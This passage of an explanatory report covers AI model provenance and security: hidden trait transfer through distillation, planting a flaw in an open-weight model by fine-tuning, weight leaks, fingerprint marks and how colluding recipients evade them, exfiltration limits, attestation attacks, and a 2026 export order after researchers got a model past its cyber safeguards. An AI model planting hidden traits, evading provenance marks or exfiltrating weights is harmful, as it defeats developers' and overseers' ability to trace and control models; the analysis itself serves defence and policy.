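The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student had different base models. For example, a Qwen student did not pick up a GPT-4.1 nano teacher's preference from numbers the teacher generated. The researchers also proved a simplified version of the result. If the two models start from the same weights and each takes one sufficiently small training step, imitating the teacher on any text cannot move the student further from the teacher.

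The hidden route is therefore unlikely to matter much in the campaigns that the agencies describe, because Kimi and Claude do not share a base model, as far as anyone knows. It matters more between models derived from the same open-weight model. Suppose a stranger plants a flaw in Heron, the Canadian model from the earlier example, by fine-tuning it. The company in Lyon then uses the stranger's model to write harmless practice sentences for its own copy of Heron. The company could read every sentence and find nothing wrong. To see the danger, it would need to know which model was the teacher and which base model the teacher came from.

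In these experiments, the student trained almost entirely on one teacher's output, and a few questions could reveal the traits. It is still unknown whether a narrow flaw would survive in a commercial model that also trained on data from many other sources.

### What a provider's records can prove

Since examining the student reveals so little, the evidence against a company comes mainly from the teacher's provider, which has each account's registration and payment details, the times and origins of its requests, and often the questions and answers themselves. Anthropic attributed one campaign to Moonshot partly because details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), OpenAI linked part of another extraction effort to people associated with Moonshot, which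 leaves open whether the company had told them to do it.

Such records can show who collected the answers, but not that anyone trained a model on them. Anthropic says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. A company collecting training data might do that, but so might one using Claude to write software, which the three agencies say MiniMax was also doing. The content of the questions is better evidence, because a programmer rarely asks for thousands of worked solutions to unrelated problems.

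The provider is also an interested party and holds the only copy of the records. An independent laboratory could compare them in confidence with the accused company's fine-tuning data and report whether the same answers appear in both. A company could clear its name much more easily if it had registered hashes of its training data before the accusation.

### What the advised sharing would collect

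The agencies advise American providers to detect suspicious prompts and accounts, subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, and share intelligence with other model providers, cloud platforms and the services that resell access to models. Sharing matters because a campaign spread over many accounts becomes visible only when someone connects them. Alibaba's alleged 28.8 million exchanges over 25,000 accounts come to about 1,150 per account, or roughly 13 a day over three months, and a programmer who uses Claude all day may easily send more.

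To connect the accounts in a campaign, an investigator has to compare them with everyone else's. The agencies recommend watching how heavily a customer uses a subscription, whether a new account reaches its limit at once, and whether traffic looks like that of a large business. SecureWorld also lists similar registration and payment details, and matching timing patterns. If companies pooled this data, they would have a record of which services millions of people use, how much, when, and with which bank card. They could learn that a law firm had started using a rival's model, or that a journalist kept accounts with three providers.

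Many innocent customers would also match the signs. A start-up may reach its usage limit on the day it launches, and a university may send thousands of similar questions to test a model. With ten million accounts, a rule that wrongly flags one account in a thousand would flag 10,000 innocent customers.

The second measure can harm customers who are wrongly suspected. The agencies recommend giving suspected accounts less thorough reasoning, among other changes, without telling the account holder, because a distiller who knew would switch accounts. They say safety researchers and outside evaluators should be told. Ordinary businesses would not be, so a software company could unknowingly build a medical product on weakened answers. Marking the answers of suspected accounts would be safer than weakening them, because it would barely affect a customer who had done nothing wrong.

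According to SecureWorld, the agencies do not specify who should organise the sharing or what legal protection participants would need. ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems* reports that Kratsios's plans include having the government warn American AI companies about foreign campaigns and help them coordinate. Such warnings require little customer data. A provider that has confirmed an account is fraudulent could send other providers the account's hashed payment identifier and the address of the server it used. The others would search their own records for a match and keep everything else to themselves. No provider would share customers' questions or the answers to them, and strict limits on how long providers keep the shared identifiers would prevent the exchange from becoming a permanent file on customers.

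This narrower exchange would miss a campaign that used new cards and servers for every provider. It would still help against a company that moves to another provider after one blocks it, as Moonshot reportedly did when it turned to Google's and Meta's models.

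## The leaks of LLaMA and a Mistral model, and the guarding of closed weights

Unlike distillation, the two best-known leaks of AI models made the weights themselves public. Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023, and an early model from the French company Mistral leaked in January 2024. Neither company reported a break-in. Both had given copies to outsiders they trusted, and in both cases one of those copies got out.

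### LLaMA and the link in the folder

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and shared the weights case by case with researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry. About a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted the model on the forum 4chan, on 3 March according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. The post offered a torrent, a way of sharing large files in which each downloader also passes pieces of the file to others, so Meta had no central server to shut down.

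Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn, looked through the first files during the download. One contained a working download link, which he took to be the one Meta had sent to the leaker. He told others about it, and Meta disabled the link within two hours. Later that night he put his own copy on a storage service with free downloads, and he assumes that thousands of people used it.

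Presser thinks Meta could have identified the leaker by looking up the link in its list of links sent. This is a guess about Meta's system, though probably a correct one. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* describes the clue as a unique code inside the model, put there to catch leakers. The two accounts probably refer to the same thing, but the difference matters because anyone can delete a file that holds a link, while a mark in the weights is copied along with them.

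Even a perfect match would have shown only whom Meta sent the link to. That person might have posted the model, passed the link to a colleague or had an email account hacked. In its statement to Vice, Meta did not deny the leak and said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process". Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* also describes a takedown notice that removed one user's copy from the code-sharing site GitHub.

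In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta how many researchers it had approved and what it had done to track LLaMA's distribution and use. They argued that Meta should have expected the model to spread (U.S. Senate, 2023). Meta could count the approved researchers from its own files, but it could not fully answer the question about tracking because people who copied LLaMA from each other left no record with Meta.

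### A Mistral model under another name

Around 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev uploaded a model, miqu-1-70b, to Hugging Face. According to VentureBeat, people soon suspected that it came from Mistral, because it used Mistral's prompt format and scored close to GPT-4 on one test. Some took "miqu" to be short for "Mistral quantized".

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed their suspicion in a post of 31 January, which Dataconomy (2024) reproduces. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". He wrote that the file was a quantized and watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2, Meta's successor to LLaMA.

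Mensch didn't name the customer or the employee, or explain how Mistral had traced them. The watermark may have identified the customer, but the customer could also have told Mistral, or Mistral could have given the quantized version to only one company. A mark in the customer's copy could not have identified one employee unless each employee had a different copy, so Mistral probably had other evidence.

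Mensch suggested in a comment on the Hugging Face page that the uploader might consider attribution, but he did not demand a takedown there. A takedown would have achieved little, since another user had already converted the model to an unquantized format and posted that version too.

There was no publicly confirmed theft of weights up to December 2025. The lapses reported at Anthropic in 2026 involved other assets. *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions that in March the company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Bloomberg reported that a group had used the restricted model Claude Mythos without permission, partly by guessing its online address. This let the group send the model questions but did not give them its weights.

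The leaks of LLaMA and the Mistral model became known because someone posted the models for everyone to download. A thief who kept a copy private would leave the developer nothing to find, so the record of known leaks may not include every theft.

### A different mark in every copy

Before sharing a closed-weight model, a developer can put a different secret pattern into each recipient's copy. These patterns are in the model's weights, unlike the marks described in the previous section, which are in its answers. A common method is to fine-tune each copy to give an unusual answer to a secret question. To trace a leaked copy, the developer asks it the secret questions and checks which unusual answers it gives.

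Suppose there are 20 secret questions and, for each one, a copy either gives the unusual answer or doesn't. That allows 2²⁰ patterns, or 1,048,576, enough for the developer to give about a million recipients a different one each. Testing a suspicious service takes 20 short questions and reveals nothing about its customers.

The scheme fails when two recipients cooperate. They can run every question they receive through both copies and, where the copies disagree, give either answer. The table shows six of the 20 marks, and the other 14 are the same in both copies.

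| Copy | Mark 1 | Mark 2 | Mark 3 | Mark 4 | Mark 5 | Mark 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient A | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recipient B | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Mixed answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The bottom row is the pattern of an innocent third recipient. Two patterns chosen at random differ in ten places on average, and two recipients whose patterns differ in ten places can make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Two of these are their own patterns. If the developer has used every pattern, the other 1,022 belong to innocent recipients.

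An honest recipient can cause the same error by accident, because losing any mark during ordinary fine-tuning changes the pattern to someone else's. If fine-tuning preserves each mark with 77 per cent probability, a copy with ten marks keeps all ten only about 7 per cent of the time.

A developer can reduce the risk of a false accusation by assigning recipients only a small fraction of the possible patterns. With 1,000 recipients and about a million possible patterns, a randomly scrambled pattern would match an assigned one about once in a thousand tries. The developer would then usually learn that someone had altered the marks, but not who. The developer needs many more marks than the minimum to identify the source as well.

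### How many marks a model can carry

Earlier methods could not supply enough marks. When the questions were ordinary English and the answers were random words, a model's general performance fell sharply beyond 256 marks. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) put 24,576 marks, which they call fingerprints, into Llama-3.1-8B without a significant loss of performance.

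The improvement came mainly from choosing answers that were only slightly unusual for the model. For each question, the program ranks the possible next tokens by probability and excludes the most likely ones, which together cover 80 per cent of the total. It then picks one of the next three at random. The resulting replies are sensible but uncommon, and the unmarked model gave them an average probability of 1.4 per cent. Teaching such a reply requires much smaller changes to the weights than teaching a random word. During training, the program also keeps pulling the weights back towards their original values and mixes in ordinary text.

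The researchers then fine-tuned the marked models on a public set of instructions. In the model with 1,024 marks, 77 per cent survived, and in the model with 8,192, just over 60 per cent did, or about 5,000. The developer can make more marks survive by leaving out the steps that protect the model's performance. When the researchers did this, 97 per cent of the 1,024 marks survived, but the score on a set of general tests fell from 61.1 to 58.0.

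Many marks also make a false match less likely. Suppose the developer tests *M* marks, and picked each secret answer at random from *k* candidates. An unrelated model will then give more than *m* of the secret answers with a probability of at most

exp(−(2/*M*) × (*m* − *M*/*k*)²)

With *k* = 3 and a threshold of 60 per cent of the marks, the limit is about 6 per cent for 20 marks and less than one in a million for 100. The developer also uses up marks by testing them, because someone running a leaked copy can block a secret question once it becomes known.

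To catch recipients who combine their copies, Nasery and colleagues put each mark in the copies of a random selection of recipients, so that any small group has some marks in common. The group can't find these shared marks by comparing copies, because the copies agree on them. For each mark found in the leaked model, the developer gives a point to every recipient whose copy has it, then suspects whoever has the most points.

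In the simulation, each of 2,048 recipients had a 24.3 per cent chance of receiving each of 2,048 marks. Each copy therefore carries about 500 marks, and any three recipients share about 29 (0.243³ × 2,048). If the three refuse every question on which their copies differ, the developer still finds the 29 marks they share. Each of them scores 29, while an innocent recipient scores about seven. With more than 2,048 marks, the method caught a member of the group almost every time.

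It guarantees identifying only one member of a colluding group, and the number of marks needed rises steeply with the group's size. The value of the formula in the proof grows nearly 800-fold between three colluders and five. The researchers think large groups are unlikely because running five models costs five times as much as running one. That holds for a company selling cheap access, but an intelligence service might accept the cost. The guarantee also assumes that the group gives any answer on which all its copies agree, but a cautious group could refuse odd-looking questions altogether.

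Finding a recipient's marks in a copy is good evidence of where it came from. Later studies have removed or weakened many marks of this kind, however, so their absence doesn't rule out any recipient. Marks also complicate signing files, since each recipient's copy has its own hash and needs its own signature.

### Inventories and limits on outgoing data

Marks help only after a leak, and only if the developer can query the leaked model. To prevent leaks, a developer first has to know which copies exist. An inventory lists each copy's hash, location and purpose, and who can read it. It has to include backups, checkpoints, quantized versions and copies held by customers, such as the one that leaked as miqu-1-70b. A program that searches the company's storage for known hashes can find renamed copies, but it will miss a copy that someone has since quantized or encrypted.

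A developer can also limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. A model the size of Kimi K2.5 takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per weight. Copying it out through a connection limited to 10 megabits per second would take 19 days. The same connection could carry about 300,000 tokens of text per second, so the limit need not slow the service much. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing data in this way.

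These limits protect large models much better than small ones. A thief could send a 15-gigabyte model through the same connection in under three and a half hours. A thief can also shrink the large model to four bits per weight, which cuts the 19 days to five, or send it in small pieces among ordinary answers. Someone still has to watch the traffic for weeks and notice that it is too high.

### Releasing the key only to a machine that proves its state

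If a developer runs its model on rented computers, the host's staff could also copy the weights from an unencrypted file. Encryption protects stored weights, but a machine has to decrypt them to use them. Some recent processors and AI chips can do both inside protected memory that the host's software cannot read. The developer can demand evidence of that protection before it releases the decryption key.

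Suppose the company in Lyon wants to run Scribe on machines in Ireland without letting the host read the weights:

1. The company encrypts Scribe, sends the encrypted file to Ireland and keeps the key on its own key server.
2. The Irish machine starts up, and its hardware computes a hash of each piece of software it loads.
3. The key server sends the machine a random number that it has never used before.
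4. Inside the protected memory, the machine creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one secret. Its hardware then signs a report containing the software hashes, the random number and the public key.
5. The key server checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate. It also checks that the software is on the company's approved list and that the random number is the one it sent, which rules out an old report.
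6. The key server encrypts Scribe's key with the temporary public key and records the release. Only the protected memory holds the secret key that can open it.
7. The machine decrypts Scribe inside the protected memory and starts answering requests.

If the host had changed the serving program to save a copy of the weights, the program's hash would have differed in step 5 and the company would have withheld the key. But a matching hash shows only which program is running. If the approved program has a flaw that lets an attacker read the weights, its hash will still match and the company will release the key.

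The host also has physical possession of the machine. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. It can extract the keys that sign the reports, which an attacker could use to forge one. Guards, cameras and sealed cabinets therefore still matter. A report also identifies the chip but not the country it is in, so a developer that needs a licence for foreign recipients has to establish the chip's location another way.

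Microsoft and Google already rent out the necessary servers, which combine protected processors with NVIDIA's H100 chips. In June 2025 Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a design for running models this way. The design shows that a leading laboratory is interested, but not that its main models run under such protection. An outsider can't tell from a model's answers whether it is protected this way.

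### RAND's five levels

How much security a developer needs depends on which attackers it wants to keep out. In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organization RAND proposed five security levels for weights, each corresponding to a class of attacker that the defences should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
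| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the scheme to research ideas. It describes weights as easier to protect, because a company can keep them on a few secured servers, while ideas also exist in documents, conversations and people's memories. A company might therefore aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas. This loses some protection, because a thief who gets the weights can learn some of the ideas from them.

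The levels describe defences but do not certify that any company has them. They also apply to everyone who holds a copy of the weights. If a developer at level 4 gives its weights to a customer at level 1, an amateur can steal them from the customer. Both LLaMA and the Mistral model apparently leaked through recipients, so stronger defences at Meta or Mistral would probably not have prevented either leak.

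### What an auditor can confirm

An auditor who visits a developer can check several facts about the custody of model weights without seeing any customer's questions, but each check depends on something the auditor has to take on trust.

| Claim | Evidence | What the auditor still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| This file is the registered model | Its hash | The developer registered the right file |
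| A machine was running approved software when it got the key | The signed hardware report | The chip maker, the software and the guards |
| The key server gave the key only to listed machines | A log that nobody can alter unnoticed, kept by a server that has proved its own state | Nobody had another copy of the key |
| A leaked copy came from a certain recipient | The marks in it | The developer did not leak the recipient's version itself |
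| A recipient has deleted its copy | The recipient's signed statement | The recipient's word |

The table omits the claim a government would most like to confirm, that no further copy of the weights exists. Imagine two companies with identical servers, logs and inventories. At one of them, an engineer copied the weights to a disk before the logging began and took it home. Copying did not change the original, so every hash, hardware report and log entry is the same at both companies, and an auditor who examines only those records cannot tell which company has the extra copy.

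An auditor can prove that a copy of a model exists by finding it, but can rule one out only by searching every place it could be. Because the file fits on a few disks, that means searching every storage device in the world. A government able to do this would also learn a great deal of unrelated information about its citizens.

A developer can offer a conditional assurance instead. If it created the weights inside protected hardware, never let them leave unencrypted, and released the key only to machines that had proved their state, then another usable copy can exist only if one of those protections failed. The protection has to cover the whole training run, because a late checkpoint is nearly as valuable as the finished model. A developer that starts encrypting on the day of release can't vouch for the months before, even if it can show an auditor a perfect record from then on.

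## The 2026 US export order on two Anthropic models

Custody records can show who holds a model's weights, but not who uses the model through its developer's servers. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use its two newest models. Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreigners, so it switched both models off for everyone.

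### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend important computer systems.

On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter that the government did not publish. Bloomberg saw a copy, and The Straits Times published its report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Lutnick demanded that Anthropic obtain a licence before providing either model to any country or any "foreign person", and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government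 directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The company disabled both models that night.

Lutnick cited laws but gave no facts. Anthropic said officials had offered only verbal evidence of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. One was Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which an order to Anthropic could not affect. Anthropic had a stake in the results of these tests, but outsiders had little other evidence to compare them with because the administration had not explained its decision.

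Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June, allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees. The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's own foreign employees also regained access. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. No public reports indicate that OpenAI had received a similar letter.

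A third letter, on 30 June, removed the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations while Anthropic discussed wider access with officials. The government thus kept some control over who used Mythos 5 even after withdrawing the order.

### Sending a file and answering a question

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular product. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that BIS had sent such letters to Nvidia about chips for China. The June letter was new in that it covered AI models.

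A developer that exports a model's weights loses control of that copy. If it instead provides access through an interface, only prompts and responses cross the border, and the developer can record use and end the service within hours.

American export law had made this distinction. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which hold that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Lutnick's order treated remote use of a model as an export. It also relied on the idea of a "deemed export", under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California counts as sending it to that person's country.

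The letter cited two legal grounds. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some basis for that fear, but finds no precedent for using the regulation against every foreigner in every country. An American customer with employees in Canada has sued, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's powers.

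A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would explicitly authorize BIS to regulate remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power in June. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because Congress sometimes legislates to clarify a power that an agency may already have. The bill had not passed by November.

Whatever the law permits, the government had a practical reason to care about access to the models. Someone who wants to break into a bank needs a model's answers, not its weights. The distillation campaigns also suggest that a customer who collects enough answers can permanently copy some of the model's abilities.

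Export controls are harder to apply to published weights. American export rules generally exempt information that anyone can obtain, and Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, gives the practical reason for leaving open-weight models alone: nobody can contain a model's spread after publication. At that point, there is no exporter to license. The US government could forbid an American developer to publish weights, but it has no such power over a developer in Hangzhou. Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* calls the application of export controls to a Chinese model file on a server in Frankfurt or Dallas "unsettled at best".

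### The 2025 rule on closed weights

The US government had once tried to license the weights themselves. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled exports of advanced chips and of the weights of the most advanced closed-weight models. The rule covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the operations used in training is

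*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of weights active at a time and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. A model like Kimi K2.5, with 32 billion active weights, would have to train on about 520 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, and developers typically report tens of trillions. The rule was therefore aimed at a handful of the largest models.

Exporters would have needed a licence to send those models to nearly every destination. According to National Law Review, BIS would have presumed against granting one except for a short list of allied countries. The rule also covered weights trained abroad if the developer had used a data centre built around American chips.

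Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it was withdrawing the rule, but it only told its officials not to enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, so a worldwide control on closed weights was formally still in place when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. That control would not have served his purpose, because Anthropic was selling access to its models and keeping the weights.

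BIS removed the control on weights on 19 November 2026, in a new rule described by Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule requires a licence for chips and servers bound for any data centre in the world that rents a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. At the end of 2026 the United States therefore had no general licence requirement written for closed weights, though the change does not prevent another letter like the one of 12 June.

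### What a licence would have to know

If a future rule again covered weights, an American developer might receive a licence to send a closed-weight model to the company in Lyon, for use only on machines that the company rents in Ireland. Officials would need several facts to enforce the licence, and the methods in the earlier sections supply only some of them.

| Fact | What can supply it | What stays unknown |
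|---|---|---|
| This file is the licensed model | Its hash | Nothing, if the file is unaltered |
| Another model derives from it | A white-box test; an honest bill of materials | Descent after very heavy alteration; distillation, if nobody recorded it |
| The model is above a compute threshold | The developer's training records | Whether those records are true |
| Copies run only in Ireland | An inventory, hardware reports and inspections | Copies missing from the inventory |
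| The recipient is the company in Lyon | Contracts, company registers and identity checks | Someone else for whom the company is acting |
| The company has not passed the model on | Logs of outgoing data; secret marks, if a copy surfaces | A copy that stays private |

Deciding which models a rule should cover is difficult. A quantized copy takes almost no computing to make, so a rule based on computing has to count what was used to train its parent as well. Distillation is a harder case, because a student model with seven billion weights trained on ten trillion tokens uses about 4 × 10²³ operations, less than half a per cent of the 2025 threshold, even if its teacher was far above it. Officials could define coverage by what a model can do instead, but they would then have to test every candidate, and a developer could not know before training whether it would need a licence. Lutnick avoided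 the problem by naming two products. That works for an order that covers one company for a few weeks, but it leaves open whether a smaller model distilled from Mythos 5 would have needed a licence.

The recipient can also change without anyone moving the model's weights, as when SpaceX bought Anysphere and became the owner of Composer 2. If the buyer had been a foreign company, a licence naming the original owner would have been out of date. Officials can find most such sales in company registers, but only if someone keeps checking after the licence is granted.

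Licensing access to a model requires knowing each user's legal status, which no method of tracking models can establish. American export law defines a "foreign person" as someone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident, with exceptions for groups such as refugees. A billing address in Ohio doesn't settle a user's status, and neither does a French passport, since its holder may be a permanent resident. Anthropic said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". To build one, it would have had to ask every user for identity documents, including Americans, because it could identify foreign persons only by ruling out everyone else. Fable 5 had hundreds of millions of users, by Anthropic's account, so a rule aimed at foreign spies would have led Anthropic to collect identity records on a large part of the American public.

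People can also use a model indirectly, through the many products that other companies build on a developer's interface, and they may never learn which model they are using. Anthropic would have had to rely on those companies to check their own customers.

The letter of 26 June took a simpler approach. It named organisations and exempted their foreign employees, so Anthropic had to identify about a hundred customers rather than individual users. Each organisation presumably knows whom it employs. This approach suits a specialised tool like Mythos 5, but a government cannot list every approved organisation for a product that it wants the public to use.

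### Why a certificate works for a crate and fails for a file

Governments have long faced similar questions about weapons and machine tools. One of their tools is the end-user certificate, a signed statement from the buyer, or for weapons often from the buyer's government, that names the final user and the purpose. The signer usually promises not to pass the goods on without permission. American law also requires licences for some re-exports, so a French company may need the US government's permission to send an American-made server to a third country.

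The rules for AI chips work similarly. A January 2026 rule on chips for China requires the exporter to certify, among other things, that the recipient has demonstrated sufficient security procedures (Federal Register, 2026). Under the November rule, the exporter must sometimes warn the buyer that a later change of use will need permission, and should keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

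Much of this paperwork would also work for model weights. A recipient can sign a promise about a file as easily as about a server, and a secret mark in each copy can partly replace a serial number. If the promise is false, a prosecutor can try to prove that in court.

But the promise is only as reliable as the method of checking it. An inspector can tell that a company has sold eight of its 64 chips by counting the 56 that are left, but will find nothing missing if the company has passed on a copy of a model.

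Controls on goods become easier to enforce as machines wear out and their owners need spare parts and repairs from the supplier. Model weights don't wear out, so a recipient that breaks its promise can keep using the version it has. It does lose future versions, which matters in a field that moves this fast.

The rule for components doesn't carry over to models either. A foreign product that contains American components is usually exempt from re-export control if they make up no more than a quarter of its value, though BIS refused this exemption in its November rule on chips. An accountant can work out that share for most goods, but if someone merges a controlled model with an uncontrolled one, nobody can say how much of the result's value came from each.

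Because the model file is so hard to track, a government may prefer to control the machines that run it. At the November threshold, a data centre can rent a Chinese company the equivalent of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips before its suppliers need a licence. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At four bits each, they occupy 1.4 terabytes, which fits in the memory of 18 H100s, though running the model takes more. A company could therefore run dozens of copies of a very large stolen model without crossing the threshold. The rule can make it harder to train new models or serve millions of customers, but it does not hinder a small team of hackers using a leaked model.

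### The case for control

An imperfect export control can still be useful if it delays access to a model's capabilities. National Law Review cites two evaluations by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. One put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models, and the other found Z.AI's GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. If the gap is similar for hacking, keeping a model like Mythos 5 from hostile states could give defenders about six months to fix the flaws it finds before a downloadable model can find them too.

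Anthropic had already been doing this voluntarily. In April, it gave an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to about 50 partners so that they could start repairs. The June order interrupted this work because it was broad enough to cover the defenders too, who lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks. A letter that exempted them from the start would have avoided the interruption.

The order also gave the government bargaining power. By the time Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had promised officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious weaknesses, and computing power for government tests. Some of these promises continued earlier work, so they cannot all be attributed to the order. OpenAI's decision to stagger its release suggests that other developers had noticed the government's bargaining power.

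The improvement in safeguards is less convincing. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses more harmless requests from programmers. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration in Anthropic's own tests. If those tests are right, the new filter does very little to hinder an attacker who uses this technique, though the government may have wanted proof that Anthropic could close a gap quickly.

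### The case against this kind of order

At a G7 summit that June, with Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI present, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned of the damage if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight. According to the Korea Herald, Sung Hoon Kim, whose company Upstage had answered the charge of copying a Chinese model, similarly warned that whoever controls the core technology "can cut off supply whenever they choose". The order was useful to Kim, who was preparing to list Upstage on the stock market and asking his government for ten times as much support. But the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) also mentions renewed efforts abroad to depend less on American technology.

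A foreign company that fears being cut off from an American model can download one that nobody can turn off. The best downloadable models are Chinese, and companies were already turning to them before the order, mainly because they are cheap and let companies keep their data private. But once a customer moves from an American service to a downloaded model, there is no longer a provider that can see misuse and stop it. If a government cuts off access often, fewer and fewer customers will remain on the services it can cut off.

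The most serious objection is to the government's secrecy, which is also the easiest problem to fix. The government published none of its letters on the two models in the Federal Register. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no other department had formally reviewed the June order and that none needed to. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants it to do so through a fair and open process set out in law. It argues that no developer could release a new model if one narrow way around a safeguard justified a recall.

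Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick 12 questions while the order was still in force. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) asks what tests had shown the risk, whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. A company that receives such an order needs those answers to comply, and its competitors need them to avoid receiving one.

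The government could do all of this without publishing instructions for hacking. The four members offered to hear sensitive evidence in a classified meeting. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a temporary control, under an existing category for new technologies, and specify the technical limits that concern it. Developers could then test their models against those limits before release, and a court could judge whether an order kept to them.

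## Customer checks at cloud providers and the risk of surveillance

Anthropic could not identify its foreign users in June 2026 because it had never needed to know who they were. More than two years earlier, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had proposed a customer identification rule for cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power over the internet. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on 29 January of that year, would have required American providers to identify their foreign customers and report any who trained certain large AI models.

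The plan combined orders from two presidents. Donald Trump ordered identity checks in January 2021 because foreign hackers were renting American servers and moving to new ones before investigators could catch up. Joe Biden's order of October 2023 added the training reports and extended the checks to foreign resellers, which buy computing from an American provider and rent it to others.

### What the proposal would have collected

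To work out which customers were foreign, providers would have had to collect the same basic details from everyone, including Americans: name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to access the account. They would then have had to verify the identity of each foreign customer, and of any foreigner who controlled a customer or owned at least a quarter of it. The Department left out national identity numbers because it considered them unnecessary and burdensome to verify.

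The provider would have kept its verification records for two years after the account was closed or last used, so that the police could obtain them. Only people who needed the records for their work would have been able to see them. The Department would have received a yearly report on how each provider ran its checks and how often they failed, but no general list of customers.

By contrast, providers would have sent the training reports to the government within 15 days. Each report would have included the foreign customer's name, payment details such as card numbers, and the time of each login. It would also have given the training run's estimated number of operations and its start and end dates, how the customer protected the finished weights, and any unauthorised access to weights in the past four years.

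Officials would have learned from the reports who was training a large model and how well they guarded it. But the reports did not have to include the model's hash or its base model, so they would have added little to any record of lineage. They also covered only training. If a foreign customer ran a stolen model on rented machines, the customer would have had to pass the identity check, but the provider would not have had to report the model.

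The Department left the threshold for reporting a model to later notices. Biden's order had set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If the Canadian laboratory had trained Heron's seven billion weights on two trillion tokens, it would have used about 8 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of that threshold. The laboratory would have had to identify itself to an American provider, but the provider would not have had to report the training. The company in Lyon might have avoided even the identity check, because it rents machines in Ireland and the Department did not count an American provider's foreign subsidiary as an American provider.

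### The objections

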